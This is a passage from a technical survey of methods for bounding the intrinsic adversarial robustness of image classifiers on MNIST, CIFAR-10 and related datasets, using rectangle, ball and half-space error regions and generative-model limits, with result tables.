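The count of at-risk images can be too high. For example, suppose images have a single pixel, the budget is 0.1, and two rectangles cover values from 0.1 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.8. The enlarged rectangles overlap and together cover 0 to 0.9. An image with value 0.45 counts as at risk because it is outside both original rectangles, but it is 0.45 away from the error region.

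With many pixels this happens less easily, because an ℓ∞ adversary can shift them all at once and leave several rectangles through different sides. The adversary is blocked only when leaving one rectangle requires raising a pixel and leaving another requires lowering the same pixel. When the mistake does occur, it makes the reported adversarial risk too high, so the estimate is still a valid upper bound on h, apart from sampling error.

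### Results for ℓ∞

Mahloujifar and colleagues set α to 1% for MNIST and 5% for CIFAR-10. Since k-means starts from random centres, they ran each search ten times and averaged the results. The percentages below are the shares of images that fall in the error region before and after expansion.

| Dataset | ε | T | Before, test | After, training | After, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 5 | 1.23% | 3.65% | 3.64% |
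| MNIST | 0.2 | 10 | 1.11% | 5.76% | 5.89% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 10 | 1.15% | 7.34% | 7.24% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 10 | 1.21% | 9.89% | 9.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 10 | 5.72% | 7.29% | 8.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 20 | 6.05% | 11.43% | 13.66% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 40 | 5.94% | 13.69% | 18.13% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 75 | 5.28% | 19.77% | 28.83% |

Subtracting the last column from 100% gives a lower bound on intrinsic robustness, such as 82% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

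The search shows that some error region achieves about 71% robustness at 16/255, and half-spaces later did much better. One of the NeurIPS referees for Mahloujifar and colleagues' paper misread the 28.83% as proof that a classifier with 6% error cannot exceed 71% robustness, and called this perhaps the paper's strongest result.

The same referee had a sounder objection to the MNIST rows. Most MNIST pixels are almost pure black or pure white, so rounding every pixel to 0 or 1 before classification could defend against attacks. A change of less than 0.5 cannot flip a pixel that starts at 0 or 1. The referee therefore expected no meaningful limit for this dataset under ℓ∞. If that is right, the low figures for MNIST are unsurprising even at a budget of 0.4, and we can learn little from them about photographs.

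Mahloujifar and colleagues tried two other datasets with α at 5%. For Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), the test adversarial risk was 11.56%, 14.82% and 18.87% at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. For SVHN (photographs of house numbers), the risk was 10.17%, 12.46% and 13.82% at budgets of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03.

The SVHN figures look worse than they are because the error regions started out too large. At the smallest budget, the region held 5.2% of the training images but 8.8% of the test images, and expansion added only 1.3 points. The ball search had a similar excess on SVHN. This may be because SVHN's official test images differ from its training images, which would violate the method's assumption that both sets are samples from one distribution.

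### Why CIFAR-10 images fall outside the rectangles

On MNIST the training and test figures agree almost exactly. On CIFAR-10 the test figure is higher at every budget, and the gap widens from 0.8 points at 2/255 to 9.1 points at 16/255. The number of rectangles rises from 10 to 75 over the same range.

The way the search draws rectangles explains much of this. For each pixel, the training image farthest from the group's centre sets the rectangle's wall, and a new image falls outside if even one of its values goes past a wall. At 8/255, the search divides about 36,700 CIFAR-10 images among 40 rectangles, or about 920 each. For any one value, a new image from the same group has about a 1 in 920 chance of being more extreme than all of them, but it has 3,072 values that could each put it outside. The true rate is much lower than it would be if these chances were independent, because neighbouring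 pixels tend to vary together and many values sit at the ends of the range. MNIST at a budget of 0.3 is an easier case, with about 3,800 images per rectangle and only 784 values.

The counts before expansion fit this account. At 8/255, the share of images outside the enlarged rectangles is nearly the same in the training set (5.55%) and the test set (5.94%). The share between the original and enlarged walls rises from 8.1% in the training set to 12.2% in the test set. So most of the extra test images outside the original rectangles are past a wall by no more than eight brightness steps.

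Adding rectangles lets the search fit the clusters of images more closely but leaves fewer images to position each rectangle's sides. The training images can't be used to tell when there are too many rectangles, so Mahloujifar and colleagues chose the number of rectangles, T, that gave the lowest adversarial risk on the test images.

Another referee noted that the test counts do not depend on the convergence theory. Mahloujifar and colleagues replied that the theory had still led them to use simple sets, and that a more complex family of sets would probably have had a larger gap between training and test figures.

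### Balls placed one at a time

For ℓ2, Mahloujifar and colleagues build the error region directly, as a union of T balls.

The centre of a ball could be anywhere in the space, which leaves infinitely many choices. They allow only training images as centres and place the balls greedily, choosing the best ball available at each step without revising earlier ones. The search keeps one list of the images that the balls already cover and another of the images that their expansions cover. Each step has three parts:

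1. Work out how many images the next ball may add. It must add at least an equal share of the number still needed, divided among the remaining balls, and at most the whole number still needed.
2. For every training image as a centre, and every permitted number k, set the radius so that the ball reaches the k-th nearest image not yet covered. Count the images that this ball would add to each list.
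3. Choose the ball for which the number added to the expansion list exceeds the number added to the coverage list by the least.

On CIFAR-10, with 50,000 training images, α = 5% and T = 5, the balls must cover 2,500 images. The first ball must add between 500 and 2,500. If it adds 700, the second must add between 450 and 1,800. The last ball must add whatever is still missing, so the finished region always meets the threshold on the training set.

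The rule favours balls with few images just beyond their surface. However, a ball that looks best at the first step may leave only bad options for later ones. Zhang and Evans later adapted the greedy search to ℓ∞ by replacing the balls with hypercubes, which are the sets of points within a fixed ℓ∞ distance of a centre.

### Balls against a single half-space

Gilmer and colleagues had built a half-space for MNIST, facing the direction in which the digits vary most. Mahloujifar and colleagues applied this heuristic to both datasets and compared it with their balls, using 20 balls for MNIST and 5 for CIFAR-10. They chose the ℓ2 budgets by multiplying the ℓ∞ budgets by √(n/π), a rule meant to give the adversary roughly the same volume of allowed perturbations in both norms. This turns 0.1 into 1.58 for MNIST and 8/255 into 0.981 for CIFAR-10. Each cell shows the share of test images in the set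 before and after expansion.

| Dataset | ε (ℓ2) | Half-space | Balls |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.58 | 1.18% → 3.92% | 1.07% → 2.19% |
| MNIST | 3.16 | 1.18% → 9.73% | 1.02% → 4.15% |
| MNIST | 4.74 | 1.18% → 23.40% | 1.07% → 10.09% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.2453 | 5.27% → 5.58% | 5.16% → 5.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.4905 | 5.27% → 5.93% | 5.14% → 5.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9810 | 5.27% → 6.47% | 5.12% → 6.56% |

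On MNIST the balls roughly halve the adversarial risk. Gilmer and colleagues chose their half-space for its large average distance from the images, 6.59, but nearly a quarter of the test images are in it or within 4.74 of it. The ball search counts the images within ε of every candidate, so it optimises adversarial risk directly.

On CIFAR-10, a single half-space, chosen without any search over positions or radii, does about as well as five balls found by searching a huge number of candidates. The balls have slightly lower totals at the two smaller budgets, but only because they start from smaller sets. The half-space grows a little less at all three budgets. At the largest, it grows by 1.20 points, compared with 1.44 for the balls.

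Both methods give much lower figures than the rectangles did on CIFAR-10, but the norms differ, so this isn't evidence that balls are better sets than rectangles. An ℓ2 budget of 0.981 lets the adversary change all 3,072 values by about 4.5 brightness steps each, while an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows eight steps each.

### Running time

One NeurIPS referee wondered whether building the rectangles would be too laborious for real problems. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 40 rectangles, Mahloujifar and colleagues took 76 minutes to compute the neighbour distances and about two hours to cluster, on a server with 32 processors. The clustering time grows in proportion to the number of images, the number of pixels and T. At 16/255, where T is 75, Prescott and colleagues say the rectangle method is at least five times slower than their half-space search, which took about two days to produce estimates for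 a range of sample sizes.

The ball search scales worse because its running time grows with the square of the number of images. In the CIFAR-10 example above, it must consider about 100 million combinations of centre and radius for the first ball alone. Mahloujifar and colleagues left a faster version to future work.

These running times make ImageNet hard to search. Its usual training set has 1.28 million images, and each image, once cropped in the common way, consists of about 150,000 numbers. If the running-time formulas hold at that size, the rectangle search with T = 40 would take roughly six months on the same server. The computation needed for the ball search would grow about 32,000-fold for the same α and T.

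Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, object that estimates of this kind cover only low-resolution datasets and don't examine how concentration changes with resolution. They shrank high-resolution images to several smaller sizes and attacked classifiers at each size. Adversarial examples became easier to make as resolution rose, even though each class occupied a shrinking part of the space, contrary to what most concentration theorems assume. Results for 32-by-32 photographs may therefore not apply to large ones.

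### Failure on Gaussian data

Nobody knows the true h for real images, so we can't directly check how close the searches come to it. Prescott and colleagues tested the rectangle search on 30,000 points from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where they could calculate h. With α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 1, the true h is 25.95%. The search returned a region that held 6.21% of the test points before expansion and 89.75% after. With α = 50%, the true h is 84.13%, and every region the search found expanded to cover all the points.

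The family of sets contains a nearly optimal set for this distribution, but the search fails to find it. One of the best possible sets is a half-space defined by a single coordinate, such as all points whose first coordinate is above 1.645. A rectangle leaves almost exactly this set outside if it has one wall at 1.645 and its other walls so far out that practically no points lie beyond them.

It fails because it puts walls on every side. A Gaussian cloud has no clumps, so k-means divides it arbitrarily, and a rectangle around thousands of its points has walls at similar distances in all 784 coordinates. A calculation with one equal-sided box shows how costly this is. To leave 5% of the points outside, the enlarged box must extend 3.99 from the centre in every coordinate. The original box is smaller by the budget of 1, so it extends 2.99. Any one coordinate goes beyond 2.99 in either direction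 with a probability of only 0.28%. But a point is outside the box if any of its 784 coordinates does so, and the probability of that is

1 − (1 − 0.0028)^784 ≈ 0.89.

This is very close to the 89.75% that Prescott and colleagues measured. At α = 50%, by the same calculation, only about one point in eight million falls inside the original box, which explains why the search found nothing useful.

This problem is smaller for photographs because pixel values have limits. If a group of images spans the whole range from 0 to 1 in some pixel, no image can lie beyond the walls there, so that pixel adds nothing to the count. Every pixel with a narrower range still adds a wall that new images can cross. Some of the 18.13% for CIFAR-10 may therefore come from unnecessary walls, and removing all but one wall leaves a half-space.

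## Searching with half-spaces

A half-space, one of the simplest sets to describe, contains every image x with w·x + b ≤ 0. The direction w is a list of n weights, b is an offset, and w·x is the weighted sum of the pixel values. Gilmer and colleagues tried half-spaces on MNIST because, among all sets of a given probability on their sphere, the one farthest from a typical point is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a flat cut.

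On the sphere, every direction for the cut is equally good. For MNIST, the candidate directions were the principal components of the images, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. The first 100 of the 784 components account for most of the variation. The half-space with the average distance of 6.59 is cut perpendicular to the first component. Because of this half-space, no theorem can show that the average distance from a digit to every set of probability 1% is less than 6.59.

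This heuristic is limited to one direction and Euclidean distance, whereas most work on robustness uses ℓ∞. Prescott and colleagues extended it to other norms, starting with Gaussian data, where they could prove which half-spaces are best.

### The Gaussian inequality for other covariances and norms

A general Gaussian has a mean θ and a covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ are the variances of the coordinates, and the other entries describe how each pair of coordinates varies together. The ℓp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of its entries' absolute values, each raised to the power p. As p grows, the ℓp norm approaches the ℓ∞ norm.

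Prescott and colleagues proved that for any Gaussian with a positive definite Σ (one that varies in every direction), any ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, and any set E,

ν(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/‖Σ^½‖_p).

Here ν is the Gaussian's probability measure and Σ^½ is the symmetric, positive definite matrix whose square is Σ. The norm ‖Σ^½‖_p is the largest factor by which this matrix can scale a vector's ℓp length. For a standard Gaussian, the norm equals 1, and with p = 2 the formula reduces to the classical inequality.

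The proof has two steps.

1. Take the standard Gaussian first. The ℓp norm of a vector never rises as p rises, so any perturbation of Euclidean length at most ε also has ℓp norm at most ε. The ℓp expansion of a set therefore contains its ℓ2 expansion, and the classical inequality gives a lower bound on the probability of the ℓ2 expansion.
2. For a general Gaussian, write each point as x = θ + Σ^½u, where u is standard Gaussian. Let A be the set of all u that map into E, so that A and E have the same probability. If u moves by η in ℓp, then x moves by at most η‖Σ^½‖_p. With η = ε/‖Σ^½‖_p, every point of A_η maps into E_ε. So E_ε is at least as probable as A_η, and the first step applies to A.

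They showed that a half-space attains this bound in two cases. One is the standard Gaussian with p > 2, where the best half-space is defined by a threshold on a single coordinate. The smallest perturbation that crosses its boundary changes only that coordinate, so it has the same size in every ℓp norm. In 784 dimensions, a perturbation of ℓ∞ size 1 can have Euclidean length 28, but only one of its 784 coordinate changes moves the point toward the boundary. With α = 5% and perturbations of size up to 1, h is therefore 25.95% in both ℓ∞ and ℓ2.

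The other case is any Gaussian distribution with p = 2, where the best half-space has its boundary perpendicular to the direction of greatest variance. Gilmer and colleagues' choice would therefore be optimal if MNIST digits followed a Gaussian distribution.

Prescott and colleagues left the remaining Gaussians open, noting that ‖Σ^½‖_p is NP-hard even to approximate for most p. However, a small change to the second step settles them. Take ℓ∞, and measure the movement of u by its Euclidean length instead. If u moves by η, coordinate j of x changes by at most ησ_j, where σ_j is that coordinate's standard deviation. So x moves by at most ησ_max in ℓ∞, where σ_max is the largest of these standard deviations, and

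ν(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(ν(E)) + ε/σ_max).

A half-space that thresholds only the coordinate with the largest variance attains this bound, so it is optimal in ℓ∞ for every Gaussian. The same argument works for the other ℓp norms, but the best direction depends on the norm.

The published bound can be much weaker than this one. Suppose all 784 coordinates have standard deviation 1 and every pair has correlation 0.5. Then ‖Σ^½‖_∞ is 19.8. For α = 5% and ε = 1, the published lower bound on h is only 5.5%, but the true value of h is 26%.

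### The distance from an image to a half-space

Using half-spaces on real images requires the distance from an image to the set. Suppose x lies outside the half-space, so that w·x + b > 0. The adversary must find a perturbation v that lowers the weighted sum by at least w·x + b. Hölder's inequality limits what v can do:

|w·v| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖v‖_p, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

No perturbation that reaches the half-space can therefore be smaller than (w·x + b)/‖w‖_q. For ℓ∞, q is 1, and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The adversary achieves the minimum by changing every pixel value by the same amount d, downwards where the weight is positive and upwards where it is negative. This lowers the weighted sum by d‖w‖₁, so d = (w·x + b)/‖w‖₁ is just enough. Other norms need unequal changes, with more of the budget on the heavily weighted pixels, but they also reach the minimum. The distance is therefore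 exactly

(w·x + b)/‖w‖_q

for an image outside the half-space, and 0 for one inside.

An image is within ε of the half-space when w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖_q. This inequality defines another half-space with the same direction and offset b − ε‖w‖_q. Counting the images within ε takes one weighted sum and one comparison per image. The formula allows perturbations that push pixel values outside the valid range of 0 to 1, so the count may be too high but never too low.

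Since the expansions are half-spaces too, a single complexity penalty covers both the sets and their expansions in the finite-sample theorem. The exponent in that penalty is (n + 1) log(m + 1) − mδ²/32. If m = c·n log n/δ² for some constant c, the second term is (c/32)·n log n. The first term is also of order n log n, unless δ is far smaller than 1/n. With a large enough c, the second term outweighs the first, and the chance of failure shrinks like exp(−n log n). On the order of n log n/δ² samples are therefore enough. Prescott and colleagues note that the earlier families need T log T times as many, which is about 150 times as many for forty rectangles.

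### An example: the brightest 5% of images

If a classifier mislabeled the 5% of images with the highest average brightness and labeled all others correctly, its error region would be a half-space in which each of the n pixel values has weight 1/n. The absolute weights sum to 1, so an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 moves average brightness by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The only images at risk are those already in the region and those at most 0.031 below the brightness threshold.

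The number of such images depends on how much brightness varies. If average brightness follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.12, for example, the threshold moves by 0.26 standard deviations and the region grows from 5% of images to Φ(−1.645 + 0.26), or 8.3%. The adversary can't move the other 91.7% into the brightest 5%, even by changing all 3,072 values by the maximum allowed.

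A half-space could instead contain the 5% of images in which one pixel value is highest. An average of pixel values varies less than the most variable value in it, because variations in individual pixels partly cancel out, so this example assumes a standard deviation of 0.25 for the single value. The table compares the two half-spaces at the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, assuming that the average and the single value are both normally distributed.

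| The region contains the top 5% by | Assumed standard deviation | After expansion, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | After expansion, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness | 0.12 | 8.3% | 5.8% |
| One pixel value | 0.25 | 6.4% | 64% |

The ℓ∞ adversary can change an image's average brightness or any one of its 3,072 values by 0.031, so whichever quantity varies more across images gives the better half-space. The ℓ2 adversary can change a single value by the full 0.5 but average brightness by only 0.5/√3,072, or about 0.009. A direction that works well for one norm can therefore work very badly for another.

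Gilmer and colleagues' half-space would have this problem in ℓ∞. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that it grew to cover 23.40% of the MNIST test images at an ℓ2 budget of 4.74. Suppose its direction w has length 1 and gives equal weight to 250 of the 784 pixels. Then ‖w‖₁ is √250, or 15.8, and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 moves the boundary by the same 4.74.

### The search

Prescott and colleagues look for a direction along which the images vary a lot but for which ‖w‖_q is small. When w has Euclidean length 1, ‖w‖₁ ranges from 1, if all the weight is on one pixel, to √n, if every pixel has equal weight. Their algorithm tries directions between each principal component and a coordinate axis:

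1. Compute the principal components of the training images.
2. Raise the absolute value of every entry of a component to a power s, restore the signs, and rescale the result to length 1. Do this for a range of powers and for every component. Each result is a candidate direction w.
3. For each candidate, set the offset b at the α-quantile of the weighted sums, so that a share α of the training images falls inside the half-space.
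4. Count the training images with w·x + b ≤ ε‖w‖_q, and keep the half-space with the lowest count.

Raising a direction's entries to a higher power s moves it towards an axis because small entries shrink relative to large ones. The direction (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.87, 0.49) at s = 2, (0.95, 0.30) at s = 4 and (0.995, 0.10) at s = 8. Its ℓ1 norm falls from 1.40 to 1.36, 1.26 and 1.09. With s = 1, the algorithm tries the components themselves, including the one that Gilmer and colleagues used.

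The third step does not exclude any better half-space. For a fixed direction, moving the boundary further out only adds images to the expansion, so the smallest half-space that meets the threshold is the best. The search therefore only has to find a direction, whereas the rectangle and ball searches have to place many sets at once.

For m images of n numbers each, finding the components takes time of order mn² + n³, and testing one candidate takes time of order mn. The running time therefore grows in proportion to the number of images but much faster with their size. ImageNet images have about 150,000 numbers each, so the covariance matrix alone would have about 22.5 billion entries. Small changes in the power made little difference to the count, so Prescott and colleagues increased the power in larger steps to save time.

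### Results

Prescott and colleagues split each dataset at random into training and test halves, searched for a half-space using the training half, and counted the test images that fell inside it. They repeated this five times with different splits. The table gives the average share of test images in the half-space before and after expanding it by ε in ℓ∞ distance.

| Dataset | α | ε | Before | After |
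|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Gaussian, n = 784 | 5% | 1 | 5.20% | 26.37% |
| Standard Gaussian, n = 784 | 50% | 1 | 49.98% | 84.18% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.1 | 1.22% | 1.35% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.2 | 1.24% | 1.52% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.3 | 1.25% | 1.75% |
| MNIST | 1% | 0.4 | 1.27% | 1.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 2/255 | 5.14% | 5.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 4/255 | 5.22% | 5.68% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 8/255 | 5.22% | 6.28% |
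| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 16/255 | 5.19% | 7.34% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.1 | 5.33% | 6.04% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.2 | 5.34% | 6.82% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 5% | 0.3 | 5.24% | 8.01% |
| SVHN | 5% | 0.01 | 5.23% | 5.56% |

The Gaussian rows compare the search's estimates with known true values. At α = 50% the true value is 84.13%, and the estimate is only 0.05 points higher. At α = 5% the true value is 25.95%, and the estimate is 0.42 points higher. The half-space in that case contained 5.20% of the test points, and even an optimal set of that size would expand to 26.6%, so the excess isn't evidence that the search chose a bad direction.

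For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the expanded half-space contains 6.28% of the test images, compared with 18.13% for the rectangles. This raises the lower bound on intrinsic robustness at α = 5% from about 82% to above 93%, close to the ceiling of 95%. Prescott and colleagues therefore conclude that concentration is not an important reason existing classifiers are vulnerable on these datasets. The result depends little on the budget. Even at 16/255, where the expanded rectangles cover 28.83% of the test images, the half-space gives a lower bound of about 92.7%.

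On MNIST, the half-space gains only 0.71 points at a budget of 0.4, which is 40% of the brightness range. This may be because MNIST's pixels are nearly binary. If a pixel is white in about 1% of the images and black in almost all the rest, a half-space that cuts it at mid-brightness has few images near its boundary.

Prescott and colleagues' Fashion-MNIST comparison contains a small error. At ε = 0.3, they give 17.46% as the test figure for the rectangles, but in Mahloujifar and colleagues' results that is the training figure, and the test figure is 18.87%. With the correction, the half-space's 8.01% compares slightly better.

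On SVHN, the rectangles contained far too many of the official test images, while the half-space contains 5.23% of the test images from random splits. This is consistent with the suspicion that the official test set differs from the training set, although a half-space is also less prone to overfitting than a set of rectangles.

### Why a few thousand images are enough in practice

The half-space estimate needs far fewer samples than the VC bound requires, on image data as well as Gaussian data. On MNIST at ε = 0.1 and CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, it came close to α, the lowest possible value, with several thousand training images.

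Much of this difference arises because the VC bound covers every half-space, while the search tries relatively few directions. Suppose it tries 20 powers of each of the 3,072 components for CIFAR-10, which makes 61,440 directions. For one fixed direction, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−2mδ²) that the sample share is wrong by more than δ at any offset. This also covers the expansions, which have the same direction and a different offset. Multiplying this bound by 61,440 and setting the result to 5% gives an error of at most 1.6 percentage points for 30,000 images.

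This calculation requires the directions to be fixed in advance, so a researcher would have to compute the components on a separate set of images. It guarantees only that the search ranks its own candidates reliably, so a much better half-space could exist in a direction it never tries.

### Optimality of the search and of half-spaces

Prescott and colleagues have not proved that their algorithm finds the best half-space for an arbitrary dataset. The number of images at risk changes in jumps as the direction turns, so the search cannot follow a gradient. It tries only directions on a limited set of paths, each running from one principal component towards the axis where that component has its largest entry, and could miss a better direction that combines two components. For a Gaussian in ℓ∞, the best direction is the axis of the most variable pixel, but the search moves towards that axis only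 if the pixel has the largest entry in some component.

Even the best half-space may not be the best set. On MNIST in ℓ2, unions of balls grew about half as much as Gilmer and colleagues' half-space. In *Characterization of Gaussian Measures by the Isoperimetric Property of Half-Spaces*, Bobkov and Houdré (1999) studied points whose coordinates are drawn independently from one distribution, with distance measured in ℓ2. They proved that in two or more dimensions, half-spaces that cut a single coordinate are optimal at every probability and budget only if that distribution is Gaussian.

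In ℓ∞, half-spaces are optimal for more distributions. *Extremal Properties of Half-Spaces for Log-Concave Distributions* (Bobkov, 1996) gives exact conditions for independent coordinates whose density has a concave logarithm. The Gaussian and logistic distributions satisfy them. The two-sided exponential distribution doesn't, although its tails are very close to the logistic's. For the two-sided exponential, a half-space can gain probability faster than a corner, the region where two coordinates are both below some value. When each has probability 49%, the half-space initially gains 0.49 per unit of budget and the corner gains only 0.42.

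Bobkov's conditions also require the distribution to extend over the whole real line, which pixel values don't. Without this condition, a half-space may not be the set that grows least, as an example with two pixels shows. Each pixel is uniform between 0 and 1, independently of the other, with α = 5% and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A half-space that depends on only one pixel grows from 5% to 8.1%. The best half-space cuts a triangle off one corner of the square of possible images and grows to 7.2%. A small square in that corner grows only to 6.5%, because its sides lengthen from 0.224 to 0.255.

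Pixels in photographs are far from independent, so these theorems don't show how much worse half-spaces are than the best sets on real images. Since h can't be below α, a better set could lower the Fashion-MNIST estimate at ε = 0.3 by at most 3 points. Apart from sampling error, intrinsic robustness for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and α = 5% is between 93.7% and 95%, whatever the shape of the best set.

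## Bounds computed from conditional generative models

The half-space search found a robust error region for CIFAR-10, which gives a lower bound on intrinsic robustness. An upper bound requires a theorem that covers every possible set, such as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Photographs don't follow a Gaussian distribution, but many image generators turn Gaussian noise into pictures, and Zhang and colleagues used this to extend the inequality to images.

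A generative model is a function g that turns a latent vector z, a list of random numbers, into an image g(z). Here the numbers come from a standard Gaussian. Zhang and colleagues used generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which the generator trains against a second network that learns to distinguish generated images from real ones. If nearby latent vectors always produce nearby images, an adversary who can cause an error with a small step in latent space can also cause it with a small change to the image.

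### Why each class has its own generator

Fawzi and colleagues had already derived limits on robustness for data from a single smooth generator, but such a generator fits separate classes badly. Its latent space has no gaps, so any path from a latent vector that produces a 3 to one that produces an 8 also produces images in between. If hardly any real digit is half 3 and half 8, these images must occupy little of the latent space, so a small step there changes the image a lot.

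A conditional generative model picks a class i with probability p_i, draws z from the Gaussian, and outputs g_i(z). The generators g_i are usually implemented as one network that takes the class label as an extra input. Each g_i has to cover only the variation within its own class, so it doesn't have to cross from one class to another.

Zhang and colleagues compared generators on MNIST using the local Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which a generator stretches small distances around a latent point. Their estimates for the ten digits ranged from 7.8 to 11.0, compared with 27.01 for a GAN trained on all the digits without labels.

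They report that Fawzi and colleagues' limit, with a constant of 27.01, is above 100% and so useless at ℓ2 budgets below 3. This is true only of a simplified version of the limit. For ten equally common classes, the exact formula gives about 82% at a budget of 3. That figure isn't comparable with the limits below because it counts every change of prediction as a successful attack.

### The theorem and its proof

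The theorem needs the generator to be smooth around almost every latent point. Formally, g satisfies the local Lipschitz condition with constant L, radius r and failure probability δ if, for all but a share δ of latent vectors z,

‖g(z′) − g(z)‖ ≤ L·‖z′ − z‖ for every z′ within distance r of z.

Let f be any classifier, and let α_i be its error rate on images of class i. If each g_i satisfies the condition with constant L_i, and r·L_i is at least ε, then

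adversarial risk of f ≥ Σ p_i · Φ(Φ⁻¹(α_i) + ε/L_i) − δ.

The proof handles one class at a time.

1. Let A be the set of latent vectors z for which f mislabels g_i(z). The Gaussian probability of A is the error rate α_i.
2. Expand A by ε/L_i in latent space. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the expanded set has probability at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(α_i) + ε/L_i).
3. Take any z in the expanded set. Some z′ in A lies within ε/L_i of it, and ε/L_i is at most r. Unless z is one of the exceptional points, g_i(z) and g_i(z′) are at most L_i · ε/L_i = ε apart. The image g_i(z) therefore has a misclassified image within the budget.
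4. Subtract δ for the exceptional points, and average over the classes with weights p_i.

The result depends only on the ratio ε/L_i, which is the adversary's budget measured in latent units, and not on the number of pixels or latent dimensions. At ε = 3, this budget is 0.27 latent units for a generator with L_i = 11 and 0.11 for one with L_i = 27.

### Errors in every class or errors overall

To get a limit on intrinsic robustness, Zhang and colleagues minimise the right-hand side over all classifiers with enough error. They do this for two kinds of classifier. If the classifier errs on at least a share α of every class, the limit is

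1 + δ − Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

where L is the largest of the class constants. For their photographs, α is 0.15 and L is about 15. At ε = 1,

Φ(−1.036 + 1/15) = Φ(−0.970) ≈ 0.166.

With δ = 0.001, the limit is 1.001 − 0.166, or 83.5%, the figure they report. Their other published limits also match this formula.

If the classifier errs on at least a share α of images overall, it can distribute its errors unevenly. Small error regions grow proportionally faster than large ones, so the most robust arrangement puts all the errors in one class. The limit is then

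1 + δ − min p_i · Φ(Φ⁻¹(α/p_i) + ε/L),

with the minimum taken over the classes. This requires α to be at most p_i for every class, because a class can't hold more errors than it has images. With ten equal classes, p_i is 0.1, so an α of 0.15 would mean an error rate of 150% within one class.

The same reasoning still gives a limit in this case. The most robust arrangement now misclassifies all of one class and half of another, so the adversarial risk is at least 0.1 + 0.1·Φ(ε/L) − δ. The resulting limits are 84.8%, 84.6% and 84.3% at budgets of 1, 2 and 3, compared with the published 83.5%, 81.8% and 80.0%. The higher figures are safer to compare with trained classifiers, because a classifier with 16.6% error overall may well err on fewer than 15% of the images in its easiest classes.

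### Estimating the Lipschitz constant

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a deep network is an open problem, so Zhang and colleagues estimated it by sampling. For each class:

1. Draw 1,000 latent vectors from the Gaussian.
2. Around each one, draw 2,000 neighbours within distance r = 0.5.
3. For each neighbour, divide the distance between the two images by the distance between the two latent vectors. Keep the largest of the 2,000 ratios.
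4. Report the 99.9th percentile of the 1,000 values kept, which corresponds to δ = 0.001.

They repeated the procedure ten times. For the photographs, the average estimates ranged from 9.4 for bullfrogs to 14.9 for pickup trucks, with standard deviations between 0.3 and 1.1. A radius of 0.5 is large enough for the theorem at all the budgets they used, since even the smallest constant, 7.8, gives r·L = 3.9.

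The third step can underestimate the maximum, because the steepest direction may not be among those sampled. Suppose a generator with 120 latent dimensions stretches one direction by a factor L and maps all the others to zero. A random direction typically has a component of only about 0.09 along the steep one. Even the closest of the two million directions sampled around all 1,000 points would have a component of only about 0.43, so the estimate would be less than half of the true constant. If the generator stretched all directions equally, the estimate would be exact.

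Underestimating the constant L makes ε/L too large, which exaggerates how far the error region spreads and makes the robustness limit too low. A classifier could then exceed the stated limit without contradicting the theorem. Fawzi and colleagues had used a stronger method for their own smoothness estimates, running gradient ascent from each of 100 latent points to find the nearby latent vector that changed the image most. Gradient ascent follows steep directions instead of relying on chance, but it can stop at a local maximum, so it doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the constant either.

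The underestimate has little effect on Zhang and colleagues' results. If the true constant for the photographs were 45 instead of 15, the published limit at ε = 2 would rise from 81.8% to 84.0%. Even a larger constant could not raise it above 85%, the maximum at this clean error.

On the other hand, the theorem's limit may be well above the true intrinsic robustness. The proof assumes that the generator stretches every latent direction by the maximum factor everywhere, but most directions stretch less, so an adversary with a given budget can move further in latent space than the proof allows for. Using one constant for all the classes also raises the limit slightly, from 80.9% with each class's own constant to 81.8%.

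### Results on generated digits and photographs

The theorem applies to the generator's distribution, so Zhang and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on generated images. For digits, they trained ACGAN, a conditional GAN, on MNIST and generated 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. For photographs, they used BigGAN, a much larger conditional GAN for ImageNet. They chose ten of its classes to match those of CIFAR-10, generated 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, and reduced them from 128 × 128 pixels to 32 × 32. They call this dataset ImageNet10.

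Zhang and colleagues compared three training methods. Adv-Train is ordinary adversarial training with PGD. TRADES is a variant that explicitly balances accuracy against robustness. LP-Certify trains a classifier with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, but it did not scale well to ImageNet10. The robust accuracies below come from PGD attacks in ℓ2. The limits assume an error of at least 1.5% for the digits and 15% for the photographs, close to the error rates of the most accurate classifiers. The rows for overall error use Zhang and colleagues' own general formula for the digits and the correction described above for the photographs.

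| Data | Classifier or limit | Clean accuracy | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated MNIST | LP-Certify | 88.3% | 74.0% | 51.1% | 23.5% |
| Generated MNIST | Adv-Train | 97.2% | 93.1% | 83.5% | 58.9% |
| Generated MNIST | TRADES | 98.3% | 94.8% | 81.8% | 57.7% |
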